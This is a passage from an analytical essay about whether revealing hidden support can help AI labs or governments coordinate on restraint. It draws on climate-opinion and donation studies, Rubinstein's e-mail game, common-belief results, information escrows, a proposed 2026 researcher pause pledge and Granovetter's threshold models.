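A study of climate opinion in the United States and China is in some ways a closer comparison for AI restraint, which also involves rival governments and well-informed elites. Mildenberger and Tingley (2017), in *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs*, used six surveys from 2014 to 2016, covering the American and Chinese publics, 1,054 scholars of international relations and just over 100 congressional staff. The publics in both countries underestimated how many of their fellow citizens accepted climate science and supported climate policies. They also underestimated support in the other country.

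Some of the questions concerned a climate agreement that the United States and China had announced in November 2014. Each country had set itself voluntary goals, so it mattered a great deal whether people expected the other country to meet its goals.

| | Expected the US to comply | Expected China to comply |
|---|---|---|
| **American public** | 64% | 47% |
| **International relations scholars** | 48% | 37% |

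Americans also guessed how many other Americans expected the United States to comply. The average guess was 59% among those who expected it themselves and 40% among those who didn't. Both groups underestimated the true figure of 64%, and each group's guesses were skewed towards its own opinion, which Mildenberger and Tingley call egocentric bias. This bias would be a problem for a pledge on AI, because an official who wants to race would tend to overestimate how many others do too.

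People who work in policy made these errors too. Congressional staff have a professional interest in knowing what voters want, but they underestimated public support for regulating carbon dioxide. Staff who opposed such regulation gave lower estimates than those who favoured it. Fang, Ettinger and Innocenti (2025), in *United Nations Environment Assembly attendees underestimate public willingness to contribute to climate action*, found a similar error among delegates at a UN meeting in 2024. The sample was 191 delegates from 53 countries, including 24 active negotiators, according to e-mc2.gr's *Underestimating support for climate action limits political decision making, study says*. According to Oxford Martin School's *Policymakers underestimate public support for climate action, Oxford research finds*, the delegates' estimates were about as inaccurate as the general public's.

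Mildenberger and Tingley then tried correcting Americans' beliefs about Chinese opinion. They told a random group that 98% of Chinese people believed global warming was happening, a figure from the researchers' own online survey in China. The group's support for the climate agreement rose by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers attribute nearly 40% of the rise to a change in what people thought Chinese citizens expected of their own government, but their estimate of that effect is 0.09 points, which is closer to a quarter of the rise. The respondents gave up nothing by supporting the agreement, and public belief that warming is happening is very different from a government's willingness to cut emissions. The study suggests that learning what a rival's people believe can soften opinion a little, but it doesn't show whether this would change a government's policy.

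The best evidence that such gaps are widespread comes from a survey by Peter Andre and colleagues of 129,902 people in 125 countries, conducted by telephone in rich countries and in person in poor ones (*Global survey shows broad majority of global population supports climate action*, 2024). While 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, on average they thought only 43% of others would. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) reports a gap of about 12 percentage points in Thailand and 44 in Guinea. According to Our World in Data, people in every country underestimated how many others would give. The survey did not offer anyone the chance to donate, so it measured only what people said they would give.

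### Willing to give, and giving

Kevin Tiede, Katharina Maur and Cornelia Betsch did offer that chance. According to the preprint *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, they ran five experiments with 5,081 people in Germany and the United States, and registered their plans before collecting the data. *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes the published version.

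In the first experiment, participants said whether they would donate 1% of their household income to the environmental charity WWF, and were then given the chance to. They also guessed how many others had said yes and how many had donated.

| | True share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| **Said they would donate** | 37% | 34% |
| **Donated** | 4% | 23% |

People were nearly right about what others said, but thought almost six times as many had donated as actually had. A second experiment asked people to support a constitutional complaint against the German government over its climate policies. Participants in this experiment also overestimated how many others took political action.

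The last two experiments tested corrections. One group read that 68% of people were willing to give 1% of their income, another read that 4% had done so, and a third read neither. (Milligan does not explain why the 68% is so much higher than the 37% in the first experiment.) The people who saw the 68% figure said they were more willing to donate. Those who saw the 4% figure were no more willing than the third group to discuss climate change, sign petitions or donate. Actual donations did not clearly differ between the three groups.

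### Guesses that drift towards the middle

Tiede and colleagues also offer an explanation of the gap that doesn't involve fear or conformity. People who know little about a large group tend to avoid extreme answers, so they underestimate large shares and overestimate small ones. The University of Erfurt's *New study on climate action published* quotes Tiede as saying that this may account for part of what researchers have called pluralistic ignorance.

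A simple formula shows how this would work:

guess = c + w × (true share − c)

Here c is the figure people would give if they knew nothing about the question, and w, between 0 and 1, is how closely they follow the evidence. The two rows of the donation table fit if w is 1/3 and c is 32.5%. Some values of w and c would fit any two rows, so this proves little on its own. But the same values give an average guess of 45% for the worldwide survey, where the actual average was 43%. For the share of Americans who worry about climate change, which was truly 66%, they give 44%, and the actual average guess was 43%. For the Saudi men they give 51%, lower than the actual 63%, perhaps because the men knew half the people in the room.

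So ordinary caution about numbers could produce gaps as large as these, even if nobody had hidden a view. It is harder to explain why people would start from about a third rather than a half. A drift towards 50% would have raised the guesses about willingness above 37%, and could not by itself have lowered the worldwide guess to 43%. Something else must be lowering the guesses, such as loud opponents, silence among supporters, or a general habit of thinking others less generous than oneself. Powdthavee and Geiger describe people as projecting their own views onto others and then adjusting their estimates downwards.

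A gap therefore doesn't prove that people are afraid to speak. One check is to ask the same people to guess the level of support for something harmless that is about equally popular. Suppose 85% of AI researchers favour some limit and 85% prefer working from home on Fridays, but colleagues guess 55% for the limit and 70% for Fridays. The drift can't explain the extra 15 points by which they underestimate support for the limit. Correcting the error could still be useful whatever caused it.

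### Disagreement about what corrections achieve

Researchers outside the Tiede study gave Milligan reasons to be cautious about its results. Madalina Vlasceanu of Stanford University thought people might need to hear about a norm several times, or experience it directly, before they acted on it. She also expected visible behaviour, such as protesting or giving up meat, to influence others more than private donations do. Mauro Bertolotti of the Università Cattolica del Sacro Cuore was not surprised by the gap between attitudes and actions, but doubted that donating within a survey is like donating in real life. Tiede agreed that more people might give if they had more time and could choose the recipient.

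Small changes are also hard to detect when only about 4% of people donate. A study with 500 people in each group would miss a rise from 4% to 6% more often than not. A finding of "no clear difference" is therefore stronger evidence against a large effect on donations than against a small one.

Another experiment did find an effect. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, asked Americans to divide $450 between themselves and a climate charity, and carried out the choices of a random few. In the control group the average donation was about $255. It was $12 higher among people who were told that 62% of Americans try to fight global warming, and $16 higher among those who were told that 79% think people should. The information had more effect on those who doubted human-caused climate change. But the participants were dividing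 money they had not yet received and probably never would, which is easier than giving up 1% of a year's income.

Results for public opinion as a whole have been less encouraging. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries and found that they underestimated how many of their compatriots believed in human-caused climate change. Giving them the true figures had almost no effect, apart from a possible slight increase in willingness to express an opinion. The researchers point out that many earlier experiments used made-up figures, which may have exaggerated the effect of giving people accurate ones. In a German study covered in University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little to boost people’s support for action*, the information also corrected people's beliefs about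 others but had no meaningful effect on their own views or intentions. Powdthavee and Geiger call the evidence mixed and say corrections tend to work best where the misperception is large.

### Why Saudi husbands and climate donors may differ

Set side by side, the experiments differ a great deal in what they asked of people.

| Study | What people learned | What they could do | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
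| Bursztyn and colleagues, men | Support in their own session | Give up $5 to sign up their wives | 23.5% to 32.0% |
| Bursztyn and colleagues, women | 82% of young married men support women's work | Take a better-paid job outside the home | 18% to 33% |
| Mildenberger and Tingley | 98% of Chinese people believe in warming | Express support for an agreement | Up 0.35 on a 0–10 scale |
| Andre and colleagues | 79% of Americans think people should act | Give away part of a possible $450 | Up $16 |
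| Tiede and colleagues | 68% are willing to give | Donate 1% of income | No clear change |

Cost is the most obvious difference. A Saudi man gave up a $5 gift card, and his family stood to gain a second wage. The women who took the mall job earned more, whereas a climate donor had less money afterwards. The effect also varied within the Saudi study. It was clear for wives applying and interviewing for jobs but uncertain for holding a job, which also depends on an employer and on the wife's own wishes.

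The two behaviours also differed in visibility. Neighbours can see a woman leaving for work each morning, so a husband who cares about his reputation has reason to find out what they think, but hardly anyone sees a donation made in an online survey. If support for restraint at AI companies works like the Saudi case, disclosure should influence public acts, such as signing a letter or testifying before a legislature, more than decisions that outsiders never see.

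The third difference, which may be the most important for AI, is the risk people face. The Saudi men feared the disapproval of other men, and the survey covered those same men, so a high count directly reduced the risk holding them back. A climate donor risks paying for something that achieves little because too few others pay. Hearing that 68% are willing does not remove this risk if most of them will not follow through, and the true figure of 4% confirms the risk.

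A company head who considers slowing down faces both kinds of risk, because investors and colleagues may disapprove and a rival may pull ahead. Counting how many rival company heads privately want restraint doesn't show whether investors would punish a delay. Reducing that fear would require a survey of investors. The count could reduce the fear of being overtaken, but only if the company head believes that people who say they want restraint will practise it. The donation experiment suggests that this belief would often be too optimistic.

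The climate results therefore seem the better guide to restraint that would cost a company billions in revenue. Disclosure would probably make support easier to express but do much less, by itself, to stop a training run. This may be too pessimistic, because Tiede's participants had to decide whether to donate regardless of what others did. Someone who refuses to donate on those terms might accept "I will give 1% if two-thirds of my neighbours do". None of these experiments offered a conditional pledge, so they test the effect of revealing support only on its own.

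### What people want for AI, and what they think others want

Most Americans say they want much stricter rules for AI companies. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults from the second half of June, in which 89% said AI companies should have to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems. The same share wanted independent reviews of those systems, and 81% thought the government should be able to block the release of a system that poses a risk. Democrats and Republicans gave almost the same answers.

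These figures measure support for regulation, which is different from support for restraint. Verasight reports no question about slowing or pausing development. A test and an outside review might delay a product by a few weeks, and many people who want these checks may also want faster progress. Respondents also gave up nothing by answering, so their answers are more comparable to the 37% who said they would donate than to the 4% who did.

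One of Verasight's experiments shows how much such answers can depend on who is behind a proposal. Respondents read about a plan to make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Only some versions named Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed it. Naming him lowered support from 69% to 64% overall, and from 59% to 48% among Republicans. People may have hidden their agreement with a political opponent, or they may have sincerely distrusted the plan because of his name. In either case, a count of supporters partly reflects opinions of the sponsor. AI companies would be awkward sponsors for a pledge, since only 9% of respondents thought the companies' proposals on regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies.

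Verasight did not report what respondents thought other Americans wanted. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) examined people's beliefs about others' views of AI in an online survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments of about 250 each. Participants consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI, and this made them less willing to adopt it themselves. The researchers suggest that correcting the error could increase acceptance of AI, so disclosure may not always favour restraint.

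If people who decide on AI policy make the same error, an honest count could reveal less support for restraint than they had assumed. That could weaken restraint that rested on an overestimate, as in the numerical example in the previous section. But the study is about willingness to use AI, and someone can enjoy using a chatbot while wanting its makers to develop the next model more slowly. The finding may also be partly due to the drift towards the middle. If most people are fairly positive about AI, others will underestimate that majority, just as they underestimate the majority for climate action.

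Because of this drift, the effect of disclosure probably depends on what the count measures. With the values that fit the donation experiment, the formula predicts people would guess that about 51% of Americans want independent safety reviews, when 89% do. An accurate count would encourage supporters of regulation. Now suppose that 10% of AI researchers would refuse to work on the next large training run unless rivals also stopped. The same formula predicts a guess of 25%, so an accurate count would disappoint researchers hoping that others would join them. Nobody has checked these values for AI, so the exact figures are tentative. Still, people probably underestimate support for common positions that are easy to hold and overestimate support for rare ones that require sacrifice.

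### How to study what governments believe about each other

The elite surveys described above measured what congressional staff and UN delegates thought the public wanted, and whether scholars expected two governments to keep an agreement. None measured what officials in one government believe officials in another privately want, on AI or on climate. That belief matters most for an agreement between states, and researchers could study it.

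The researchers would need to survey officials and advisers who work on AI in the foreign, defence, trade and science ministries of at least two rival countries, such as the United States and China. A university in a country that both sides trust could run the survey, keeping names separate from answers as the Saudi study did. The main question should describe a specific act, for example, "Would you want your government to accept an inspected limit on the largest training runs if the other government accepted the same limit?" Officials would then estimate how many of their counterparts had said yes, and how many of those counterparts expected them to say yes. The last estimate matters because officials who know that the other side wants restraint may still think the other side has misjudged them.

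With 100 officials in each group, a list experiment would be too imprecise, because its margin of error would be about 28 percentage points. To find out whether officials hide their views, the researchers could ask a random half of them to answer on the record and the other half anonymously. A large difference in support would be evidence of preference falsification. To separate falsification from the drift towards the middle, they could include a less sensitive question with about the same level of support, such as one on sharing reports of AI accidents.

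Half of the officials would then learn how their counterparts had answered. To test whether this changed behavior as well as opinions, the researchers could invite every official to a week-long joint meeting on inspection methods. Attending would take time and be visible to colleagues. After six months, the researchers could check who had attended and whether anyone had proposed a limit inside their own ministry.

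Suppose 70% of officials on each side turned out to favour the limit, while each side thought only 40% of the other did. This would be the best evidence so far that hidden support is an obstacle to restraint between states. It would not show that a government was 70% likely to act, because a few senior people can overrule everyone else. The survey should therefore also ask officials how likely they think the other government is to keep to the limit, and how likely that would have to be for them to recommend joining.

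Aumann's objection also applies here, because officials who wanted the other country to slow down could exaggerate their own side's interest in a limit. Anonymity would not prevent this, because false answers would still shift the total. Officials in China may also find a promise of anonymity harder to believe. Retired officials could speak more freely and have less to gain from misleading anyone, but they may no longer know what their former colleagues think.

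## Choosing what to publish so that support becomes common knowledge

Suppose a survey finds that most researchers at rival laboratories privately favour restraint. Whoever holds the result could quietly tell each laboratory, which seems safest because it embarrasses nobody, but the laboratories may still not act. Fred and Barney, the company heads in the earlier example, each learned in private that the other favoured slowing down, and neither acted, because neither knew what the other had heard. They could send each other confirmations, but Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that no number of confirmations is enough for players who reason strictly.

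### Why confirmations are never enough

In Rubinstein's game, two players face one of two possible situations, and only one player learns which. The earlier assurance payoffs can serve as an example. Each player gets 4 if both show restraint and 2 if both race. If only one races, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Developer A runs tests that show whether the next generation of AI systems is dangerous. There is a 20% chance that it is, in which case both developers have the assurance payoffs. If the systems are safe, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. When the tests show danger, A's computer automatically e-mails B's. B's computer confirms, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10% chance of failing to arrive, and the exchange ends when one fails. Each developer then sees how many messages it has received and chooses whether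 to race.

1. Suppose B has received nothing. Either the systems are safe (80%), or they are dangerous and A's first e-mail failed (2%). B puts the chance of danger at 2/82, or 2.4%, and races.
2. Suppose A has sent the first e-mail and received no confirmation. Either the e-mail failed (10%), or it arrived and B's confirmation failed (9%). The chance that B knows about the danger is therefore 9/19, or 47%. If B doesn't know, it races. So A can be at most 47% sure of B's restraint, and it needs to be more than 67% sure. A races.
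3. Suppose B has received the first e-mail but no reply to its confirmation. By the same arithmetic, there is only a 47% chance that the confirmation reached A. If it didn't, A races, for the reason in step 2. So B races too.

The same argument applies to every later message. A developer that has received no reply thinks it slightly more likely that its own last message failed than that the reply did. It therefore suspects that the other developer is one message behind and, by the previous step, better off racing.

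More reliable e-mail doesn't help. If each message fails with probability ε, the chance that the last one arrived is

(1 − ε) / (2 − ε)

which is always below one half. With a failure rate of 1%, the exchange lasts for about 100 messages on average, and the chance is 49.7%. By then both developers know about the danger, each knows that the other knows, and so on through dozens of levels. They still race and get 2, when they could have had 4.

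Meetings can have the same flaw if each one leaves out some of the people who matter. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on the game, extends Rubinstein's conclusion to more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. A round of dinners between pairs of company heads could therefore leave each of them unsure what was said at the dinners they missed.

### How strong a belief has to be

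People can coordinate without full common knowledge. In *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, Monderer and Samet (1989) replaced certainty with a probability, p. A fact is common p-belief if everyone thinks it at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone thinks so, and so on without end. If p is high enough for the payoffs, people can coordinate almost as well as they could with common knowledge.

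To show that this condition holds, it is enough to find an event that everyone believes has happened, with probability at least p, whenever it happens. There is no need to check an endless list of beliefs. Suppose an independent auditor runs the safety tests instead of A and posts a public warning if they show danger. Each developer has a 10% chance of missing the warning. If both see it, each is 90% sure that the other has seen it too, so "both have seen the warning" is such an event with p at 0.9, and the danger is common 0.9-belief.

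In the assurance game, p has to be above 2/3. If a developer sees the warning and expects a rival that has also seen it to restrain, it gets 3.6 on average from restraint and 2.9 from racing, so it restrains. The failure rate is 10%, the same as in the e-mail game, where A could never be more than 47% sure. The warning works better because neither developer's knowledge depends on whether the other's last reply got through.

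People can coordinate without a public announcement. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, which makes coordination possible again if messages fail rarely enough. With the assurance payoffs, the mediator's messages would have to fail less than one time in three. Betty's separate conversations with Fred and Barney might have been enough if both men had known beforehand that she would report to each of them on Friday. Before anybody signs, a pledge holder should therefore publish the rule for who will learn what, and when.

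A larger group needs a more reliable announcement. Suppose each of five developers benefits from restraint only if all four rivals join in. If each rival has a 90% chance of seeing the warning, the chance that all four see it is 66%, just short of 2/3. If each has a 95% chance, it is 81%.

Doubts about sincerity also make the same figure harder to reach. If A is 95% sure that B has seen the announcement, but only 70% sure that B will then keep its word, A puts the probability of restraint at only 66.5%, and it races. Better publicity could raise this to 70% at most, because publication can remove doubt about who knows what but not about whether B will keep its word.

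### What people do with private and public news

Real people are less strict than Rubinstein's players. Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* describes four experiments that Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker ran in 2014 with 1,033 people. Each participant played a butcher or a baker. The baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit that depended on the butcher making hot dogs. The butcher would want to make hot dogs only if the price was high that day.

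The experimenters varied how players heard about a good price. With private knowledge, a messenger told the baker, who had no idea what the butcher knew. With shared knowledge, the baker also knew that the butcher had heard. In a deeper version of shared knowledge, the butcher also knew that the baker had heard, but there were no further levels of knowledge. With common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced the price to the whole market. Thomas gave rounded results in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), and Pinker gave slightly different ones in a lecture covered in the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*.

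| What players had | Chose the joint option (Thomas) | Chose the joint option (Pinker) |
|---|---|---|
| **Private knowledge** | About 15% | About 10% |
| **Shared knowledge** | About 50% | Just under half |
| **Common knowledge** | About 85% | About 90% |

Pinker's figure for shared knowledge covers both versions, so an extra level of private assurance seems to have added little. Many of the bakers with shared knowledge were taking a bad risk. In the simpler version, the butcher knew the price but didn't know that the baker knew it, a position in which only 10% to 15% of players chose to cooperate. If butchers and bakers behaved alike, most of the bakers who made buns would have found that the butcher had made no hot dogs. Only the loudspeaker raised cooperation above the two-thirds that the assurance payoffs require, though the experiment used different payoffs.

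These rates may not apply to AI. The players were told the price of hot dogs, a plain fact from a source they had no reason to doubt, whereas a count of pledges is a claim about what other people will do, and some readers will suspect the organisers of inflating it.

Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, found more evidence that people try to coordinate with too little shared knowledge. In their game, two colleagues arrive at work 10 minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. They want to meet in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go straight to the office, and going to the canteen alone carries a large penalty. Someone who arrives at 8:50 knows their colleague came at either 8:40 or 9:00, and the chance that it was 9:00 makes the canteen too risky. Someone who arrives at 8:40 must then allow for a colleague who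 came at 8:50 and chose the office for this reason. The same reasoning applies to every earlier arrival time, as it does to each of the e-mails, so strict reasoners would never meet in the canteen.

The 802 participants tried to meet at the canteen even when each knew very little about what the other knew, and they kept trying after heavy penalties for missing each other. So private reassurance between AI companies might still lead to some restraint, but a company convinced by two phone calls could end up holding back alone while its rival waits for a third.

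People are much better at recognizing public events than at tracking layers of beliefs about beliefs. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) showed participants scenes such as two security guards noticing a coffee spill. They then asked whether it was reasonable to say the guards had beliefs about each other's beliefs 18 levels deep, which nobody can follow. When the guards had seen the spill in full view of each other, 89.5% of participants said it was, compared with 17.5% when each guard had watched from behind a bookshelf. Seeing someone else see the same thing appears to replace the endless chain of reasoning. But some people, like the 17.5%, treat private news as though everybody shared it. A company head who has heard in confidence that rivals want to slow down may wrongly assume that the rivals have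 heard it as well.

*Rational Ritual* (Chwe 2001) explains ceremonies, and some advertising, as ways to create common knowledge. People sitting in a circle facing inwards can see each other paying attention. Apple introduced the Macintosh in 1984 with an advertisement during the Super Bowl, when each viewer knew that millions of others were watching. This mattered because a computer is more useful if many other people buy the same kind. Letters to the same households would have delivered the same facts, but recipients wouldn't have known who else had read them.

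So an obscure web page may not be public enough, even if everybody reads it. De Freitas and colleagues compare such cases to residents who each watch a vandal through a gap in their curtains and don't know that their neighbours are watching too. For a pledge among researchers, it would be better to announce the count from the stage of a major conference, or to send it to every eligible researcher in a single message that lists the recipients' laboratories.

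### Four ways to run a pledge

A pledge needs publicity to work, but publicity is also what makes signing dangerous. The organiser can divide the two in several ways.

| Method | What becomes common knowledge | Who is exposed meanwhile | What a failed drive shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Private survey with a published total** | The share of respondents in favour on a certain date | Nobody by name, if the group is large | Few respondents agree, or few people replied |
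| **Running public list of names** | Who has signed so far | Every signatory from the first day | Few people will sign openly |
| **Anonymous running total** | How many have signed so far | Nobody in public, but the holder has the names | Few people have signed, for unknown reasons |
| **Information escrow** | Nothing until the set number, then the names and the total together | Nobody, unless the holder leaks | Fewer than the set number signed |

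The survey is the only one of the four that counts opponents. If 300 people sign a list at a company with 1,000 researchers, the other 700 may disagree, be afraid, or never have heard of it. If 300 out of 500 survey respondents say yes, readers also learn that 200 said no. But answering a survey doesn't commit anyone to act, and the donation experiments described above suggest that many people who say they are willing would not follow through.

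Public names are the easiest to check, and they let colleagues judge whether the signatories are serious people. But publishing names also puts the whole burden on whoever signs first. The first signatories are likely to be people with little to lose, such as those about to leave or already known as critics. Their colleagues may then conclude that only outsiders support restraint, which would make it harder to correct a mistaken belief about what the majority thinks.

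An anonymous total spares early signatories this exposure, but the public has to trust whoever keeps the count. People may also still be able to work out who signed. If a team of eight discusses the pledge on Monday and their department's total rises by two on Tuesday, their manager can make a good guess at who the two are. Publishing totals only once a month, and only for groups of at least, say, 50 people, would reduce this risk.

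In an information escrow, a trusted holder keeps statements secret until a set number of matching ones arrive. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, proposed such escrows as a remedy for what they call the first-mover disadvantage. In their main example, a victim of sexual harassment deposits a complaint, and the holder forwards it to the authorities only after receiving at least one more about the same person. Callisto, a reporting system that American universities began using in 2015, applies the idea by letting survivors of sexual assault ask for a match with anyone else who names the same attacker. Ayres and Unkovic also discuss whistleblowing, and cases such as dating at work, where merely expressing interest might count as harassment, so the holder would reveal it only if it was mutual.

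The dating case is the closest to a pledge between two company heads. Each would deposit the statement "I will slow down if the other does", and the holder would publish both or neither. This protects them better than an anonymous total, which offers little anonymity in a group of two. But if A signs and nothing is published by the deadline, A knows that B did not sign, while B learns nothing about A. With five companies, a signatory would know only that at least one of the other four did not sign. Secrecy wouldn't remove the antitrust problem, so the companies would need legal clearance for the arrangement before using it.

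The e-mail game matters again when an escrow opens. If the holder writes to each signatory separately and asks for a reply before going further, the signatories may start waiting for each other again. A single announcement, at a time everybody knew beforehand, avoids this.

### The pledge proposed for AI researchers in May 2026

A forum post from May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, combines three of these methods in a proposed pledge for AI researchers. Its author suspects that many researchers keep working on technology that worries them partly because they feel powerless alone. The author modelled the pledge on a moratorium in synthetic biology, where researchers agreed to stop work towards "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules) because they could not rule out a catastrophe. The author was not in a position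 to run the AI pledge and offered it to anyone willing to do so.

Each researcher would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier laboratory signed. The proposal doesn't set K or N. Stopping could mean taking a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walking out against company policy, or coming to work but doing only safety research. The provisional list of laboratories is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

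The plan starts with a survey asking staff whether any version of the pledge would appeal to them and what might stop them from signing. If a version did appeal, a website would collect signatures under real names and keep them secret until every laboratory had reached N signatures. Until then, it would show only a running total for each laboratory under a label, such as 27 for "Org. A", 98 for "Org. B" and 125 for "Org. C". The totals are meant to show the public how many researchers are ready to make a sacrifice, and to let signatories know when to start making plans.

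The condition that every laboratory must reach N protects signatories from stopping while a rival's staff carry on. One commenter on the post estimated that the laboratories behind the leaders trailed by only two to five months, so a year's pause would need people from xAI to take part. But the condition also lets the least willing laboratory decide the outcome. If each of the seven had an 80% chance of reaching N, independently of the others, the chance of all seven doing so would be only 21%. Dropping the two Chinese companies would raise it to 33%, but the author doubts whether Western researchers would still sign. Chinese researchers might face government scrutiny as well as losing their jobs.

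A fixed N would also affect companies unevenly. If N is 100, a company with 200 capability researchers could lose half of them and one with 2,000 only 5%, so a successful pledge might help the larger company pull ahead. Setting N as a percentage would be fairer, though someone would have to establish how many researchers each company has.

Another difficulty is that the anonymous labels seem more useful for impressing the public than for reassuring staff. A researcher who sees 27, 98 and 125 can't tell which figure includes their own colleagues, or whether 27 is most of a small team or a small part of a large one. In the Saudi experiment, the men learned how many people in their own room agreed with them. A researcher who mainly fears colleagues' disapproval would want the same kind of figure, but so would the employer. The website could show each verified signatory the total for their own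 laboratory, though with a hundred signatories that total would probably leak.

Without identity checks, anyone could invent signatories, including an employer who wanted to discredit the count. The obvious check is to send a message to a work e-mail address, but the employer may be able to see it. The author offers no real solution and doubts that a risk-free one exists. Signatories could instead use a personal device to show a payslip to an outside lawyer, which would be slow but manageable for a few hundred signatures. The survey raises the same problem. It would probably also need a university or similar partner to review its ethics, because taking part could endanger people's jobs.

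Signers have some protection from retaliation, because nobody's name appears until N colleagues have also signed, and a company would find it harder to dismiss 100 researchers than one. But when the condition is met, the website publishes every signer's name, and the company could use the list to dismiss them. Some signers may also not have the savings to go without pay for K months. For them, the safest option may be to come to work and do only safety research, if their managers allow it.

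Foreign researchers on an H-1B, a common American work visa, have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs. Someone dismissed in the first week of a three-month stoppage might have to leave the country before it ended. By one estimate, about two-thirds of the top AI talent in the United States was educated abroad, although some now have citizenship or permanent residence. A low count could therefore hide a good deal of support among people whose visas make signing too risky.

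The author would let people revoke a pledge if their circumstances changed, and expects them to do so when they leave the laboratory. This is humane, but it makes the count less reliable. Signing carries little risk while the total is far below N, and people can use the running total to decide when to back out as well as when to prepare for a stoppage. One remedy would be to ask every signatory to reconfirm within two weeks of the total reaching N, and to reveal the names only if N people at each laboratory did so. Withdrawals after that would count as broken promises.

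The proposal may also work only for a limited time. The author thinks laboratories still need their researchers enough for a walkout to slow them down, but agrees that researchers may be losing this power.

### Whether failure would be informative

The author argues that a failed pledge would also help. If few researchers signed, or the total never reached N, this would show that researchers are reluctant to act, which would undermine the case for letting the industry regulate itself. A successful pledge would also strengthen the case for government action by showing how worried researchers are.

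The two claims can't both be right for the same reader. If one result would make an official more inclined to regulate, the opposite result has to make that official less inclined, unless the official was already certain of the outcome or considered it irrelevant. Officials who expected researchers to act might be disappointed by a failure and turn to regulation. Others would conclude that the people who know the technology best aren't very worried, and a company that opposed regulation would have good reason to encourage that conclusion.

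A failed pledge is also weak evidence about private support, because many other things could cause the failure. Suppose the pledge has a 95% chance of failing if support is weak, and an 80% chance of failing even if support is strong, because of visas, fear and the seven-laboratory condition. Someone who initially thought weak and strong support equally likely would put the chance of weak support at 54% after a failure, and the chance of strong support at 80% after a success. These figures are only illustrative, but success will be stronger evidence than failure for any pledge that demands a lot of its signatories. The organisers would learn more from the preliminary survey than from a failed pledge, because the survey lets them ask people directly why they won't sign.

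### When a low count becomes common knowledge

The greater danger is that people will mistake a low count for low support. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 researchers at a laboratory would sign if they expected 200 colleagues to join them. In the first month only 60 have heard of the pledge, and 24 of them sign. A researcher who had thought that perhaps a third of the laboratory agreed now sees 24 signatures on the website, or 2.4% of the laboratory, and knows that colleagues and management have seen them too. Before the launch, those who favoured restraint could put the lack of visible support down to nobody having asked. Now the pledge seems to confirm the mistaken belief it was supposed to correct, that few colleagues agree with them.

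Organisers can lower this risk by gathering the first 100 signatures privately and announcing them together. They can also publish the number of people who have had a chance to sign. "24 of the 60 who opened the form" suggests much wider support than "24" alone, although people who open such a form are probably more sympathetic than their colleagues.

Hiding the total until it reaches a set level only partly conceals weak support. If the organisers have promised to announce the count at 200 and six months pass without an announcement, people can infer that fewer than 200 have signed. That is less discouraging than learning that only 11 have signed, and it leaves room for a second attempt. A deadline of, say, six weeks also helps by ending a failed drive quickly, since an open-ended total can look weak for years.

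Organisers need to set the rule for publishing a count before they see the result. Once readers suspect that only good counts are published, they will assume that any unpublished count was bad, and will trust the published ones less. It is safer to test the wording and the size of N in a small trial, without announcing a drive, and to go public only with a rule that the organisers would be willing to follow even if the count were poor.

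Sometimes the count will be low because few people want restraint. Publishing it would disappoint the organisers, but governments and company heads would learn that support is low, which they could not learn from an escrow. The survey is therefore better for measuring support. An organiser who already has good evidence of hidden support, and wants to turn it into action, has more reason to choose the escrow.

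## Reading a count of conditional pledges

A published total of nine signatories out of ten governments could describe a group in which seven are ready to hold back together, or one in which none are. This depends on the signatories' thresholds, meaning how many others each of them needs to hold back before it will do the same. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) showed that changing a single threshold can greatly change how many people act.

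### Why small differences matter

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One person will riot alone, one will join after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins in, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If somebody who needs two rioters replaces the person who needs one, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows. Newspapers would describe a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. Granovetter concludes that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

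Averages can mislead in the same way. In another of his examples, 100 people need to see an average of 25 rioters before joining in, and their thresholds follow a bell curve. When the thresholds are close together, at most about six people riot. Once the standard deviation passes about 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100. A survey that reported only average willingness would not reveal this difference.

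A high threshold also doesn't mean weak support. Teachers without tenure are easier to dismiss, so Granovetter expects them to wait for more colleagues to strike before joining than tenured teachers would. Both groups may want the same pay rise. Similarly, a government that will join only if eight others do may want restraint as much as one that needs only two, but have more to lose by acting early.

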